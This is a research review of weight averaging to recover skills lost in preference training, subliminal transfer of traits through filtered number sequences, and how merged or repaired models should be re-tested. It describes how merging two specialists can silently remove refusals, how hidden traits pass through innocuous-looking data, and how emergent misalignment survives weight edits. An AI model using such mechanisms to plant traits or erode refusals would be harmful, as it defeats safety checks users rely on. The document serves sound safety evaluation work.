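Safety training can damage other skills, a loss often called the alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied this loss in OpenLLaMA-3B. They first taught the model to follow instructions, then trained it on preferences for helpful and harmless answers. In each round, the model generated several answers to every prompt, a reward model trained to predict human preferences scored them, and the researchers trained the model on the best ones. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

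Lin and colleagues recovered lost skills, with some loss of reward, by averaging the weights from before and after preference training in various proportions. They compared this with stopping the training early, penalizing changes to the weights, using LoRA, and training the model to imitate its earlier outputs. Averaging gave a better trade-off between skills and reward than nearly all of these. On two of three benchmarks, it also beat replaying pretraining text during preference training, even when that method used up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data.

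The best proportion differed between layers. Averaging the lowest layers improved both the reward and the other skills, and the team suggests that these layers hold features useful to both, such as representations of words. They therefore developed a version with a separate proportion for each part of the network.

It is hard to tell from these results how much the method reduces safety, because the reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness. A small drop in reward could come from slightly worse answers everywhere or from the loss of a few important refusals. Anyone using this method to recover skills therefore needs to measure refusals separately.

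*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) also reports that averaging after training recovers skills but lowers reward. Its alternative is to merge at every training step, combining each update with the direction in which earlier instruction tuning moved the weights. This gave higher rewards and a smaller loss of skills than the standard optimizer AdamW, but it requires control of the training run, so it cannot repair a finished model.

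### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire another model's traits without receiving any of its weights, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 as subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. A student model fine-tuned on 10,000 of the remaining replies may then name cats as its favorite animal, even though it never saw the instruction.

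According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes from teacher to student as long as the two share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the effect more cautiously, as most consistent when both derive from the same model. Any capable student should be able to learn an ordinary message about cats, so the message in the numbers seems to depend on how a particular network happens to connect numbers with animals.

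A small network shows how this could work. In the base model, prompts about numbers activate units 1 and 2, each with strength 1, and prompts about animals activate only unit 2. The teacher's trait raises unit 2's output weight by 1, so the teacher's output on number prompts also rises by 1. A student with the same base model learns to match that output. Gradient descent divides the change equally between the two active units, so unit 2's output weight rises by 0.5 and the student acquires half the trait. In a student that starts from different weights, animal prompts might activate unit 3 instead. That student can match the teacher on number prompts just as well, but its answers about animals do not change.

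The same reasoning applies to small changes in any network. Let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + τ and the student's be θ₀, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jτ. If the student reduces half the squared difference with learning rate η, its first step is ηJᵀJτ. The dot product of this step with τ is

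η‖Jτ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the step either moves the student some way along the teacher's task vector or has no component along it. A student with another start has different derivatives, so this guarantee disappears.

Subliminal learning is therefore evidence about shared starting weights, even though no weights are copied. The training data passes on a change in the teacher's outputs, and training on it turns that back into a change in the student's weights. This reproduces the teacher's trait only if the two networks store related behavior in corresponding places. Adding a task vector requires the same correspondence.

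The guarantee covers the direction of the first step but not the strength of the resulting trait. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the size of the LoRA update and vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals. After training, at one LoRA size, on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training but only 12.9 percent with an empty one. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. These results make subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait, but they do not test whether a shared starting point matters, because teacher and student always came from the same model.

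### What to test again

Testing the original models cannot show that a merged model is safe. For example, a model might refuse a request when an internal score is above 1, and the score might normally be 3. If two specialists each lower the score by 1.5, both still refuse, with scores of 1.5. Adding both task vectors lowers the score to 0, so the merged model complies. Tests that record only whether each specialist refused would miss this risk, because they don't measure how close each came to complying.

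The merged model therefore needs its own tests, at the exact proportions its users will run. These should cover direct and disguised harmful requests, as well as harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They should also cover any ability to judge degrees of harm, because the Gemma merges kept refusing while that ability collapsed. The skills that motivated the merge need testing too, since a model that has lost them may look safe only because it can't do much. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that passing fixed refusal tests did not predict robustness to adaptive attacks, and that a merge's effect on safety depended on the base model.

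Tests should also include the languages and system prompts that the model will encounter in use. In subliminal learning, a trait can be prominent under one system prompt and nearly invisible under another. Tests should also look beyond the known traits of the source models, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher had.

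A repaired model needs to be tested again, because suppressing a behavior does not necessarily remove its cause. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the weights of models after fine-tuning had made them broadly misaligned, and none removed the underlying disposition. Blocking the relevant internal directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, but it also prevented the model from learning the narrow task it was being trained on.
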